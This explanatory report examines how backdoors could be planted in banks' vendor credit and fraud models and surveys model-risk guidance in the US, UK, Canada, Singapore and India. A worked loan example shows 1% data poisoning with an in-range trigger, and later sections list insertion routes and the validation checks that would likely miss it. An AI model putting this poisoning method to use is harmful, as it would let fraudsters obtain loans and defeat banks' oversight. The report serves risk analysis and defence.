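# Detecting backdoors in vendor credit and fraud models under bank model-risk supervision

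## What is a backdoor in a credit or fraud model, and how could one reach a bank?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret pattern; otherwise, the model works normally. Banks use machine-learning models to decide who gets a loan and which transactions to review for possible fraud. Many banks buy these models or pay another firm to build or host them. These banks still answer to their supervisors for models they did not make. Their main safeguard is validation, in which people independent enough to be objective critically review whether a model works as intended and where it fails.

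### From a row of fields to a decision

A credit model takes one row of fields per applicant, such as income, loan amount and purpose. It usually outputs a probability of default, defined as the likelihood that a borrower defaults over a fixed horizon (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*). The bank compares this number with a cut-off and approves or declines the application. Fraud models work similarly, but a high score often sends the case to an investigator. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, a case study from a German insurer, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) trained a fraud model on vehicle claims. It flagged 727 of 1,542 test claims, of which 88 were fraudulent, and missed four frauds.

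That model consisted of boosted trees, which are many small decision trees whose outputs add up, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a common implementation. Suppose an applicant earns 24,000 and wants a 60-month car loan. The sum starts at −1.5. One tree adds 0.7 because the income is below 25,000, another adds 0.4 because the term is longer than 48 months, and a third subtracts 0.2 because the loan is for a car. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the total, s = −0.6, into a default probability of about 35%. A bank that rejects applicants above 20% would decline the loan. If another path through the trees subtracted 2.5 for one particular combination of field values, an applicant with that combination whose total was otherwise −0.6 would score about 4% and get the loan.

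Baesens and colleagues call boosted trees, often paired with a separate tool to explain their outputs, the standard solution for highly accurate scorecards. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, say that financial firms often prefer decision trees to neural networks because regulation calls for interpretable models. That reason is weaker for a boosted model that sums several hundred trees than for a single tree. Boosted trees are also no longer clearly the most accurate option. When Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 credit-default datasets, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results. Both are tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained networks that make predictions for a new table by reading labelled example rows at the time of use. A bank that adopts one usually gets the pre-trained network from outside,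 which adds another component whose training the bank did not see.

### A backdoor in a loan table

Suppose a vendor trains a loan model on 5,000 past loans, and an attacker has altered 50 of them. Each altered record shows an amount of 10,000, the purpose "home repair", a term of 48 months and the outcome "repaid", whether or not the borrower really repaid. The *poisoning rate*, the share of training records that the attacker has altered or added, is 1%. The amount, purpose and term together form the *trigger*, the pattern that activates the backdoor. The *target label*, the answer the attacker wants from the model, is "will repay". This is an *in-range trigger* because all three values are common in ordinary applications, so no single field looks odd.

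The table shows six later applications. The last column gives the model's output after someone changes the amount, purpose and term to the trigger values but leaves income unchanged.

| Applicant | Income | Amount | Purpose | Months | What happened | Answer as filed | Answer with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52,000 | 10,000 | car | 36 | repaid | will repay | will repay |
| B | 18,000 | 15,000 | other debts | 60 | defaulted | will default | will repay |
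| C | 31,000 | 6,000 | home repair | 48 | repaid | will default | will repay |
| D | 24,000 | 12,000 | car | 60 | defaulted | will default | will repay |
| E | 45,000 | 8,000 | home repair | 36 | defaulted | will repay | will repay |
| F | 16,000 | 10,000 | medical | 48 | defaulted | will default | will default |

*Clean accuracy*, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, is four out of six, because the model misjudges C and E. The *attack success rate*, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the target label, is five out of six. This overstates the trigger's effect, since the model would have approved A and E without it. Of the four applicants the model declined, the trigger changes the answer for three. The difference matters in practice because Pleiter and colleagues found that, on one of their datasets, the in-range trigger values already led an unpoisoned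 model to the target label in most cases.

A clean accuracy of two thirds is realistic for loans. Pleiter and colleagues measured 66 to 67% for five unpoisoned models on a dataset of 589,000 loans, and poisoning barely changed the figure. Because such models already get about a third of their answers wrong, a few bad loans approved through a trigger would be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors.

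### Error, bias and evasion

Applicant E's loan and the four frauds that the insurer's model missed were honest modelling errors, which nobody planned and nobody can produce at will. A validator looking from outside may not be able to tell such errors from sabotage. *Outsourced Intelligence* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, gives the example of a system that approves 87% of applications in one quarter and 79% in the next. Either a weaker economy or interference could explain the drop. A careful attacker would probably leave even less evidence, because a few dozen accomplices with a trigger would hardly change a large lender's approval rate.

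Unfair treatment through proxy variables also differs from a backdoor. A proxy variable is a field that stands in for a characteristic the lender may not use, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Baesens and colleagues cite earlier research that found discriminatory bias in scorecards and judged machine-learning models especially vulnerable to it. This bias acts on ordinary records and affects a whole group, so comparing outcomes between groups can reveal it. A backdoor doesn't change those averages until somebody uses the trigger. The two can overlap, in which case the people harmed would see only the discrimination. For example, O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes an attacker who adds a rule to the scoring code that denies favourable answers to a certain group.

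In an evasion attack, somebody alters an input until a model gives the wrong answer, without tampering with the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), includes real cases of evasion in financial fraud. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, many with masks or deepfakes, by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. These fraudsters exploited weaknesses that the system already had. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness during development and uses it later, which is why NIST describes backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs.

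NIST also separates backdoors from two other results of poisoned data. Availability poisoning degrades the model for everyone, and ordinary performance measures usually detect the damage. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen records and needs no trigger.

These categories are easier to define than to tell apart in a running model. Researchers have found single small changes that fool an image classifier on most images, even when it has no backdoor. An input change that fools a credit model for many applicants therefore does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without extra assumptions about the attack. Whether a behaviour is a backdoor depends on how it got into the model, and the evidence for that is often in the data, code and change logs around the model.

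### Routes into the bank

Four of the attacker capabilities in NIST's taxonomy matter most here: control of the training data, the source code, the model itself and the inputs it later receives. An attacker can easily control inputs in lending, since anyone can apply for a loan. The routes below give an attacker the other three.

**An insider at the vendor** can alter records or code and may know which tests the model has to pass. Schneier on Security's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* raises the possibility that an insider at a credit card company could train a fraud detector to overlook certain fraud, and stresses the financial incentive. O'Reilly describes a cruder variant, a rule in the production scoring code that is triggered by an applicant aged 0 with 99 years at the same address. Such a rule is outside the trained model, so a reviewer who examined only the model's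 trees would miss it. The insider can profit by sharing the trigger with accomplices or selling it. The vendor as a company has much less reason to try, because it could lose all its customers if the backdoor were discovered.

**Shared or purchased data.** An attacker can plant records in the training data without touching the model. Kühlem and colleagues consider a dishonest broker, or a single local branch, whose records the firm trains on. Lower premiums bring an insurance broker more sales and higher bonuses, and a loan broker on commission would have a similar motive. The attack is difficult because the broker does not know how the firm prepares its data, and a routine step such as deleting duplicates can remove the planted records. The person who later uses the trigger also cannot change many fields, such as age or city. In lending, the label "repaid" depends on what borrowers actually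 do, so a broker who cannot edit the ledger would have to make sure the planted loans were repaid.

A backdoor could also enter through **a compromised training pipeline**, the chain of platforms, libraries and scripts that turns data into a model. An outsider who breaks into it can have much of an insider's power. *Outsourced Intelligence* describes this as more worrying than a dishonest vendor. It cites a January 2025 IBM report on attacks against machine-learning platforms and an August 2025 incident that reportedly exposed more than 5,500 private code repositories, but describes neither as a case of a backdoored decision model. An organised fraud ring would gain most directly from such an attack. The essay also raises the possibility that a state could plant a trigger and wait. Its only evidence for this in credit models is an analogy with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group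 that kept access to US infrastructure for up to five years.

A backdoor could reach a bank through a replaced model file. Anyone with write access to the place where a trained model is stored can swap the file, so the bank may validate one model and run another. Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models* reports about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, in February 2024. Those files carried harmful code, and a fifth of them opened a remote connection into the machine. An attacker who wants loans rather than control of the computer would need a file with altered decisions, which a malware scan is unlikely to catch.

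Kühlem and colleagues note that an attacker can add a backdoor in a later update, when the model is retrained long after the first review. The bank may have little say in the timing. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed how firms can have limited control over vendors' changes and often get short notice of them (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). An attacker who could use one of the other routes benefits from waiting for an update, because the second review is likely to be less thorough than the first.

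Banks' exposure to these risks is hard to measure. The latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority gives a rough idea for the UK. Third-party implementations made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). More than half of the reported systems were generative AI, so the third-party share among credit and fraud models may be quite different. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings rest largely on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

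### The record of real cases

There seems to be no publicly documented backdoor in a production credit or fraud model. *Outsourced Intelligence* reports no confirmed case of a vendor-hosted credit model that secretly approved fraudulent loans, and a simple web search found none. NIST's list of real poisoning attacks covers Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all three, the attackers relied on the system learning from new data after release, which makes these cases relevant to the update route.

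The lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety. A backdoor leaves a model's ordinary accuracy intact, and a loan that defaults after a triggered approval looks like any other bad loan. A bank that suspected a backdoor would struggle to prove intent and would have little reason to publish. IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* reports research concluding that a malicious contractor can plant backdoors that existing detection strategies miss.

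Even so, there are reasons to think real cases are rare. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount because the attacker needs some control over training, and criminals tend to use easier methods. In one study NIST cites, attackers got phishing pages past a commercial detector simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. Forging a payslip is likewise far less work than poisoning a training set. There is too little public evidence to tell how common backdoors are, so a validator has no base rate to start from.

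### What the bank can see

The tests a bank can run for a backdoor depend on what the vendor lets it examine. With *score-only access*, which is normal when the model runs on the vendor's servers, the bank can submit records and read scores but cannot see inside the model. It can change one field at a time and watch how the score responds, which may reveal a trigger if the bank happens to try the right combination.

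*Model-file access* means that the bank holds the trained model and can inspect its trees or weights to search for the trigger, without the training data. *Development access* adds the training data and the code, so the bank can also look for the poisoned records and retrain the model.

Spectral Signatures, the detection method that worked best in Pleiter and colleagues' experiments, needs the training records. They note that it can hardly be used when an untrusted party trained the model, because the attacker will not hand over the poisoned samples. Development access therefore helps only to the extent that the bank can verify that it received the data actually used to train the model.

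## What do US supervisors expect of a bank that uses a vendor's model?

On 17 April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise most US banks jointly replaced the model-risk guidance that banks had worked under since 2011. The Federal Reserve published the new text in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026) (Bulletin 2026-13). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a companion letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

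US supervisors expect a bank to understand a vendor's model and keep checking it, even when the vendor withholds the code and data, but they do not mention backdoors.

### Which models and banks the guidance covers

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This clearly includes boosted trees that output a default probability, but not simple arithmetic or rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, but other AI models are covered. The agencies don't define generative AI, though a tabular foundation model that only returns a default probability would probably count as non-generative.

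Because the guidance excludes rule-based software, a bank could read it as covering the trained model but not the production scoring code around it, where an insider could add a rule. The 2011 guidance was harder to read that way because it treated the input, processing and reporting components as parts of the model and asked banks to validate all of them.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. This is a big change for some banks. The FDIC's version of the old guidance generally exempted only banks with less than $1 billion in total assets, and the Federal Reserve's version applied to every bank it supervised, though it allowed for differences in size and complexity.

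### What the agencies count as sound practice

How much work a bank should do on a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure (how much of the bank's business relies on it). If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model and watch for changes that would make it material. A model that decides most of a bank's car loans would need much more work.

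The agencies want banks to subject material models to "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

Validation has three components in the guidance. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and development tests. Because theory may be hard to evaluate for some models, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. That alternative suits a boosted model with several hundred trees. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. Ongoing monitoring looks for a decline in performance as customers, products or markets change. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need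 may use the model before validation if it gives more attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls.

The agencies describe a model inventory as common industry practice and say that adequate documentation helps. This language is milder than in 2011, when they told banks to keep an inventory and to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates.

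### The two paragraphs on vendor models

The guidance covers vendor models in two paragraphs at the end. In the first, the agencies acknowledge that some components may be proprietary, so the bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. The principles of model risk management still apply.

US supervisors expect either the bank or an outside party to validate the vendor's product. Sound practice includes understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The bank should then use monitoring and outcomes analysis to check that the model stays accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose. If the model has been customised for it, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

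A bank with score-only access can do the monitoring, because it has the scores and eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. The agencies don't explain how a bank can understand development data it has never received. It might settle for a written summary from the vendor that gives the source of the loans, the dates and the default rate.

Such a summary helps a bank judge whether the model suits its borrowers, but it would reveal little about poisoning. Suppose a fifth of the 5,000 loans in the earlier example had defaulted, and the attacker randomly chose which 50 loans to mark "repaid". About ten defaults would disappear from the data, and the default rate in the summary would fall from 20.0% to 19.8%.

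### Legal force

The guidance sets no enforceable standards. The joint text states that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism, and the FDIC's letter narrows this to non-compliance "alone". According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's 2026 document, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk. "Unsafe or unsound" is a broad legal ground for action against imprudent conduct that endangers a bank.

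If a bank buys a loan model and never asks about the training data, an examiner (the agency official who inspects the bank) cannot criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. If the bank also lets the model make most of its lending decisions, ignores rising defaults and loses heavily, the examiner could treat its conduct as unsafe or unsound. This is harder with a backdoor because it causes no loss until somebody uses the trigger. Until then, the examiner would have to base the case on weak management alone.

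### What the 2011 guidance asked of vendors

The earlier document, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was also guidance, but it was much more specific and set out what banks "should" do. The FDIC adopted it in 2017 with technical changes, and the full wording is in the FDIC's copy, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). The table compares the earlier and later guidance for banks that use a vendor's model.

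| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Have a process for selecting vendor models | Not spelled out |
| Design | Require the vendor to explain the components, design and intended use | Understand the design and conceptual soundness |
| Test results | Vendors should supply results showing that the product works | Understand the performance |
| Limitations | Vendors should state limitations, assumptions and problematic uses | Not spelled out for vendors |
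| Development data | Obtain information on the data and assess whether it represents the bank's situation | Understand the data |
| Missing code | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | Acknowledges the problem but names no substitute |
| Monitoring | Expect the vendor to monitor and disclose results; also monitor with the bank's own outcomes | Monitor and analyse outcomes |
| Customisation | Document and justify it | Document, justify and evaluate it |
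| Vendor documentation | Ensure that enough is available to validate the model | Not spelled out for vendors |
| Loss of the vendor | Keep knowledge in-house and have a contingency plan | Not spelled out |

Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs and seeing how the output changes. Benchmarking means comparing a model with other models or data. Both were useful suggestions for a bank that couldn't see inside a model. The 2026 text still mentions benchmarking in its general section on validation, but it does not mention sensitivity analysis.

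The biggest change in 2026 is that the agencies describe what a bank should understand and leave it to the bank to get the information. In 2011, they told banks to require evidence from the vendor and described what vendors should provide.

Some of the other general provisions dropped in 2026 also bear on backdoors. Under the FDIC's copy of the old guidance, banks were expected to have controls ensuring that only approved parties could alter a model's code and that every change was logged and open to audit. This was the closest the old guidance came to a defence against tampering. It also recommended changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions between them. A backdoor trigger that combines an amount, a purpose and a term is an interaction of this kind. A later section covers whether such a test would find one.

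Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that this guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The 2026 guidance lets the timing of reviews and validation depend on factors such as the model's purpose, method and frequency of change. If a bank took this as permission to skip validating updates, an attacker could use an update to insert a backdoor.

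The OCC's bulletin also rescinds the Comptroller's Handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. At the same time, the agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to comply with anti-money-laundering law. A bank can still keep its old practices, and banks that wrote their policies around the 2011 text may well do so.

### Does "model risk" include sabotage?

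Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance mentions tampering, poisoned data or hidden triggers, so whether either one covers a backdoor depends on how the agencies define model risk.

In 2011 US supervisors defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. They gave two main causes, which were fundamental errors that make outputs inaccurate for their intended use and incorrect use of a model. The backdoor's trigger got applicant B approved, and B defaulted. That approval was wrong for the bank's purpose, so it arguably fits the first cause. The fit is imperfect because the guidance's examples of errors are honest mistakes, such as a poor choice of sample or a shortcut in a complicated calculation.

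The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so if a bank loses money on a loan it made because of a model's output, the loss falls within the definition whether the fault was an accident or sabotage. On this point the new guidance is broader than the earlier guidance.

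The new definition of model risk covers fewer kinds of harm. The 2011 definition also included damage to a bank's reputation, which the Federal Reserve removed from its examinations in June 2025. A backdoor that rejected applicants from a particular group would hurt those applicants first, but under the new definition it would count as model risk only if it cost the bank money, for example through fines or lost business.

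The rest of the 2026 text gives a bank little reason to look for deliberate tampering. The agencies list assumptions, complexity, input quality and data constraints among the factors that raise a model's inherent risk. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention who could have altered the model. A bank that rated models by these factors alone would give two similar models the same rating even if one vendor let any contractor edit its training data. The agencies also want validators to have expertise in modelling, but do not mention security. A validator can justify testing for a backdoor under the definition of model risk, but the agencies do not explicitly ask for such a test.

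### The guidance on third-party relationships

Questions about a vendor's security fit more naturally in separate guidance from June 2023. The OCC's text of that guidance covers third parties that supply banks with products, services and other activities, so it applies to model vendors. It covers five stages of the relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. During due diligence, a bank could ask who can change the vendor's training data, code and model files. But if one team reviews vendors and another validates models, each may assume the other has asked.

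The 2023 guidance will probably be replaced soon. On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement. The existing guidance stays in effect until they adopt a final version, according to the National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies later extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

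Under the proposal, a relationship would warrant heightened oversight only if an attack, breach, disruption or similar event could cause serious harm, such as material financial loss, and there were a material likelihood of that harm. A backdoor in a model that scores all of a bank's loans could cause serious harm, but a material likelihood of that harm is much harder to show without a publicly documented case. Examiners would also defer to a bank's reasonable judgment. Many important model vendors would probably still get close oversight because of more familiar risks, such as outages or data breaches.

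The proposal would also narrow banks' oversight of their vendors' suppliers. A vendor's use of subcontractors would not by itself create a presumption that the bank oversees them directly. The bank would rely on the vendor to manage its suppliers, which could include the broker who provides training records. An arrangement with no written agreement, or with no clear payment or other exchange, would probably not count as a third-party relationship. A pre-trained tabular network that a bank downloads for free might therefore fall outside the guidance, although a licence could count as a written agreement.

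Like the April guidance, the proposal would be non-binding. The National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance* notes that the agencies could still act on legal violations, unsafe or unsound practices, or other material risks from poor management of third parties. Banks would also remain liable for what vendors do when performing regulated banking activities on their behalf, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

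### The promised request for information

In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information about model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI. Such a request collects public comments and imposes no new rules. It was still a plan in June, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies do not seem to have issued it by early December 2026, so it is not publicly known whether it will cover poisoned data or access to vendors' models. The announced scope includes "AI-based models" as well as generative and agentic AI, so the request could cover credit and fraud scores.

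The FDIC has issued a different request about how it examines banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC asks how examiners should assess banks' responses to AI threats, ransomware and software vulnerabilities. It also notes that growing reliance on outside technology providers has increased banks' exposure to cyber risks. A backdoored model could be one of those risks, but the reported questions do not mention one.

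On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI systems, which asks them to consider system permissions, security and vendor arrangements. It creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that the April guidance remains the reference for other models. Examiners therefore have more detailed prompts about security for a bank's chatbot than for the boosted-tree models it uses to decide loans.

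Examiners' questions may matter more than these documents. Reuters' sources said the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and were also asking about vendor oversight, subcontractors and contingency plans. Contingency plans for vendor models are among the items the April guidance no longer spells out, but a bank that dropped its plans could still face questions about them.

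### Relief for banks or a weaker lever over vendors

The case for the change is that the old approach had become a poor use of effort. When the agencies proposed replacing the 2023 third-party guidance, they argued that people had applied it as a checklist, regardless of how likely or serious a risk was. Their April guidance makes a similar case for tailoring the work to the model's materiality and the bank's own risks. A validator who spends less time on trivial models has more time for the one that approves loans. Banks had asked for changes, though not necessarily on this scale. In an October 2025 comment to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), a trade group, called for clearer guidance on models and vendors but preferred targeted improvements to a comprehensive overhaul.

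Critics worry more about what supervisors can still enforce. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. She warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. Her complaint was about examiners' powers in general, but vendor models raise a further problem, because a bank can no longer tell a reluctant vendor that its supervisor expects the bank to obtain developmental evidence and test results.

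A very large bank may not need that argument, since a vendor that wants its business will probably negotiate over access. Smaller banks have less bargaining power. In late 2025 the OCC issued a *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* to examine the difficulties community banks face with essential service providers. Most of these banks are also below the $30 billion threshold, so the guidance that remains is less likely to apply to them.

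Even when banks could use it, the 2011 section on vendor models was not designed to find backdoors. A vendor could have complied fully with it by accurately describing a poisoned model's design, supplying good test results and listing the known limitations, without knowing that someone had altered the training data.

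## What do supervisors outside the United States require?

Supervisors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and India hold a bank responsible for the vendor models it uses. They set this out in guidance that does not explicitly direct banks to look for hidden triggers. A binding European Union law explicitly covers data poisoning in credit scoring, but the duty to guard against it falls mainly on the vendor and does not start until December 2027.

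### Legal force and start dates

The main UK text is *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers all models that inform business decisions, including vendor models. It sets expectations rather than rules, but the PRA can act under its binding rules on risk management if a bank handles its models badly.

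The PRA applies the statement only to UK banks, building societies and certain large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Other firms may follow it if they find it useful. Many smaller lenders have no such permission, and they probably depend on vendors the most. The $30 billion threshold in the new US guidance leaves a similar gap.

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies, and to the branches of foreign banks, regardless of how they calculate their capital. The guideline is not a statute, but OSFI expects institutions to follow it and can step up its supervision of those that fall short.

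The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that the expectations on third-party AI are in the 2028 phase. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but an institution that ignores them can expect a worse risk assessment from MAS.

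The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued its final model-risk guidance on 3 December 2026. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the RBI describes the document as "in the nature of Guidance" and sets no timeline, so each lender decides when to implement it. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) lists the institutions covered, which range from foreign banks to rural co-operatives and include credit information companies. These companies compile borrowers' records and sell credit scores, so some vendors in India are themselves subject to the guidance.

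### What a bank should check

Under SS1/23, a UK bank that uses a vendor model should satisfy itself that somebody has validated the model to the bank's own standards, verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate its own use of the model. Validating its use includes monitoring the model against the bank's own outcomes. These expectations are closer to the 2011 US guidance than to its replacement.

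OSFI puts more weight on the data itself. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions imposes risk management requirements*, it expects institutions to have controls that verify the quality and appropriateness of data, and to identify and manage third-party data as well as third-party models. A Canadian bank that buys loan records to train its own model therefore has to treat those records as a third-party risk, which matters if a dishonest broker supplies poisoned data.

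In Singapore, MAS proposed in its November 2025 consultation that institutions test third-party AI in the setting where they would use it, including with their own data. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* also lists supply-chain assessments among the proposals. For a vendor's credit model, such an assessment could cover the broker who provided the training records and any pre-trained network inside the product. Before writing these proposals, MAS studied banks' practices and published its observations in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which covers validation and third-party AI in separate parts.

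The scrutiny that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects depends on what the AI does. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough for drafting emails, while credit decisions call for stricter scrutiny and stronger controls. Institutions should also keep an inventory that includes details of the training data. A bank that can see only a vendor model's scores would have to rely on what the vendor chose to disclose about that data.

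The RBI went furthest in its June 2026 draft of *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), which required lenders to validate every third-party model independently, whatever certificates the vendor supplied. EconoTimes reports that the final guidance includes the same expectation, but its account may partly follow the draft. It describes a board committee approving high-risk models, whereas *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the RBI gave this job to a senior management committee.

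As described earlier, a backdoor can enter a bank through later updates or extra rules in the scoring code. The RBI's draft covered updates thoroughly. Lenders were to assess the impact of any change before making it, keep a log of versions and approvals, and define what counts as a material change, which would trigger a new validation. They were also to consider how a vendor's updates might alter the behaviour of an important AI model. OSFI lets institutions set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed, according to the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*.

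Those criteria could determine whether anyone examines a backdoored update. If a bank revalidates only when accuracy moves by more than one percentage point, an attacker who poisons 1% of the new training data would probably avoid triggering revalidation, because poisoning barely changed clean accuracy in the loan experiments described earlier. A bank that also treated any change in the training data as material would at least examine the new model.

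Like the US agencies, the RBI excludes purely rule-based systems from its definition of a model, so extra rules in the scoring code might fall outside it. But Mint reports that lenders still need appropriate risk management and governance for such systems if they are material to the business. The PRA similarly expects firms to consider applying parts of their model-risk framework to complex decision rules that materially affect business decisions. A reviewer in either country would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring the code around a bank's main lending model.

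### When the vendor keeps its workings secret

The PRA accepts that vendors will not disclose proprietary information. The Bank of England's *PS6/23* records that the PRA revised its expectations on vendor documentation after consulting with firms. Deloitte's *From principle to practice model risk management takes effect* explains that the bank must receive enough information to validate its use of the vendor's model, which is less than validating the model itself. A bank could show that the scores rank its own borrowers well, that staff apply the right cut-off and that the product suits car loans without learning how the vendor trained the model.

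Canadian institutions asked OSFI for more specific guidance on third-party "black-box" models, whose workings the user cannot see. OSFI added some guidance on third-party models and referred institutions to Guideline B-10, its guideline on third-party risk, which covers topics such as due diligence, contracts, audit rights and subcontractors. A Canadian bank is therefore supposed to read the two guidelines together, which makes it harder for its validation and vendor-review teams to ignore each other's work.

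MAS says an institution should first obtain adequate assurance from the vendor and assess whether the AI suits its intended use. If the assurance is inadequate, the institution should add compensating controls, Lianhe Zaobao reports. If it still cannot bring the risk within its own limits, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank might respond to a secretive vendor by letting the model approve only small loans and sending the rest to its own staff. This would cap what an accomplice could gain from an undetected trigger.

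The RBI's final guidance is the most specific about substitute tests. Where a lender has limited access to a model's internal functioning, Kumari reports, it can use three kinds of check:

- It can test outputs against predefined benchmarks. A lender might require a vendor's model to separate good borrowers from bad ones at least as well as its current scorecard.
- It can back-test, which is a form of outcomes analysis. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers an average default probability of 5%, about 50 of them should have defaulted.
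- It can assess whether outputs are stable and robust. An applicant's default probability should not jump from 4% to 35% because her income fell from 31,000 to 30,900.

A lender can run all three with access only to the model's scores. They help against a backdoor only if a test record happens to contain the trigger, and the guidance, as reported, does not call for lenders to try to include such records.

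The June draft relied more on contracts. It would have required lenders to obtain enough technical documentation to validate the model, along with audit rights for themselves and the RBI. The final version lets lenders adjust their due-diligence and contractual requirements when information about a model is unavailable, but they must still identify and mitigate the risks that arise from the missing information.

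This retreat has a good practical justification. The guidance covers urban co-operative banks, and a small co-operative cannot make a global software company hand over its training data. A rule it could not meet would have forced it to give up the model or pretend to comply. But the flexibility also helps vendors that could share more and would rather not. Large Indian banks have lost a useful argument when negotiating audit rights, much as US banks did in April.

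### Where the guidance mentions tampering

SS1/23 does not mention data poisoning or hidden triggers. Its data requirements mostly concern whether data are suitable, representative and free of inappropriate bias. OSFI's main concerns in E-23 also seem to be design, data quality, explainability and monitoring, not sabotage. A validator in either country could reasonably argue that a poisoned record is bad data and that a backdoor is a flaw in the model, but an overworked validation team could just as reasonably spend its time on the risks its supervisor has spelled out.

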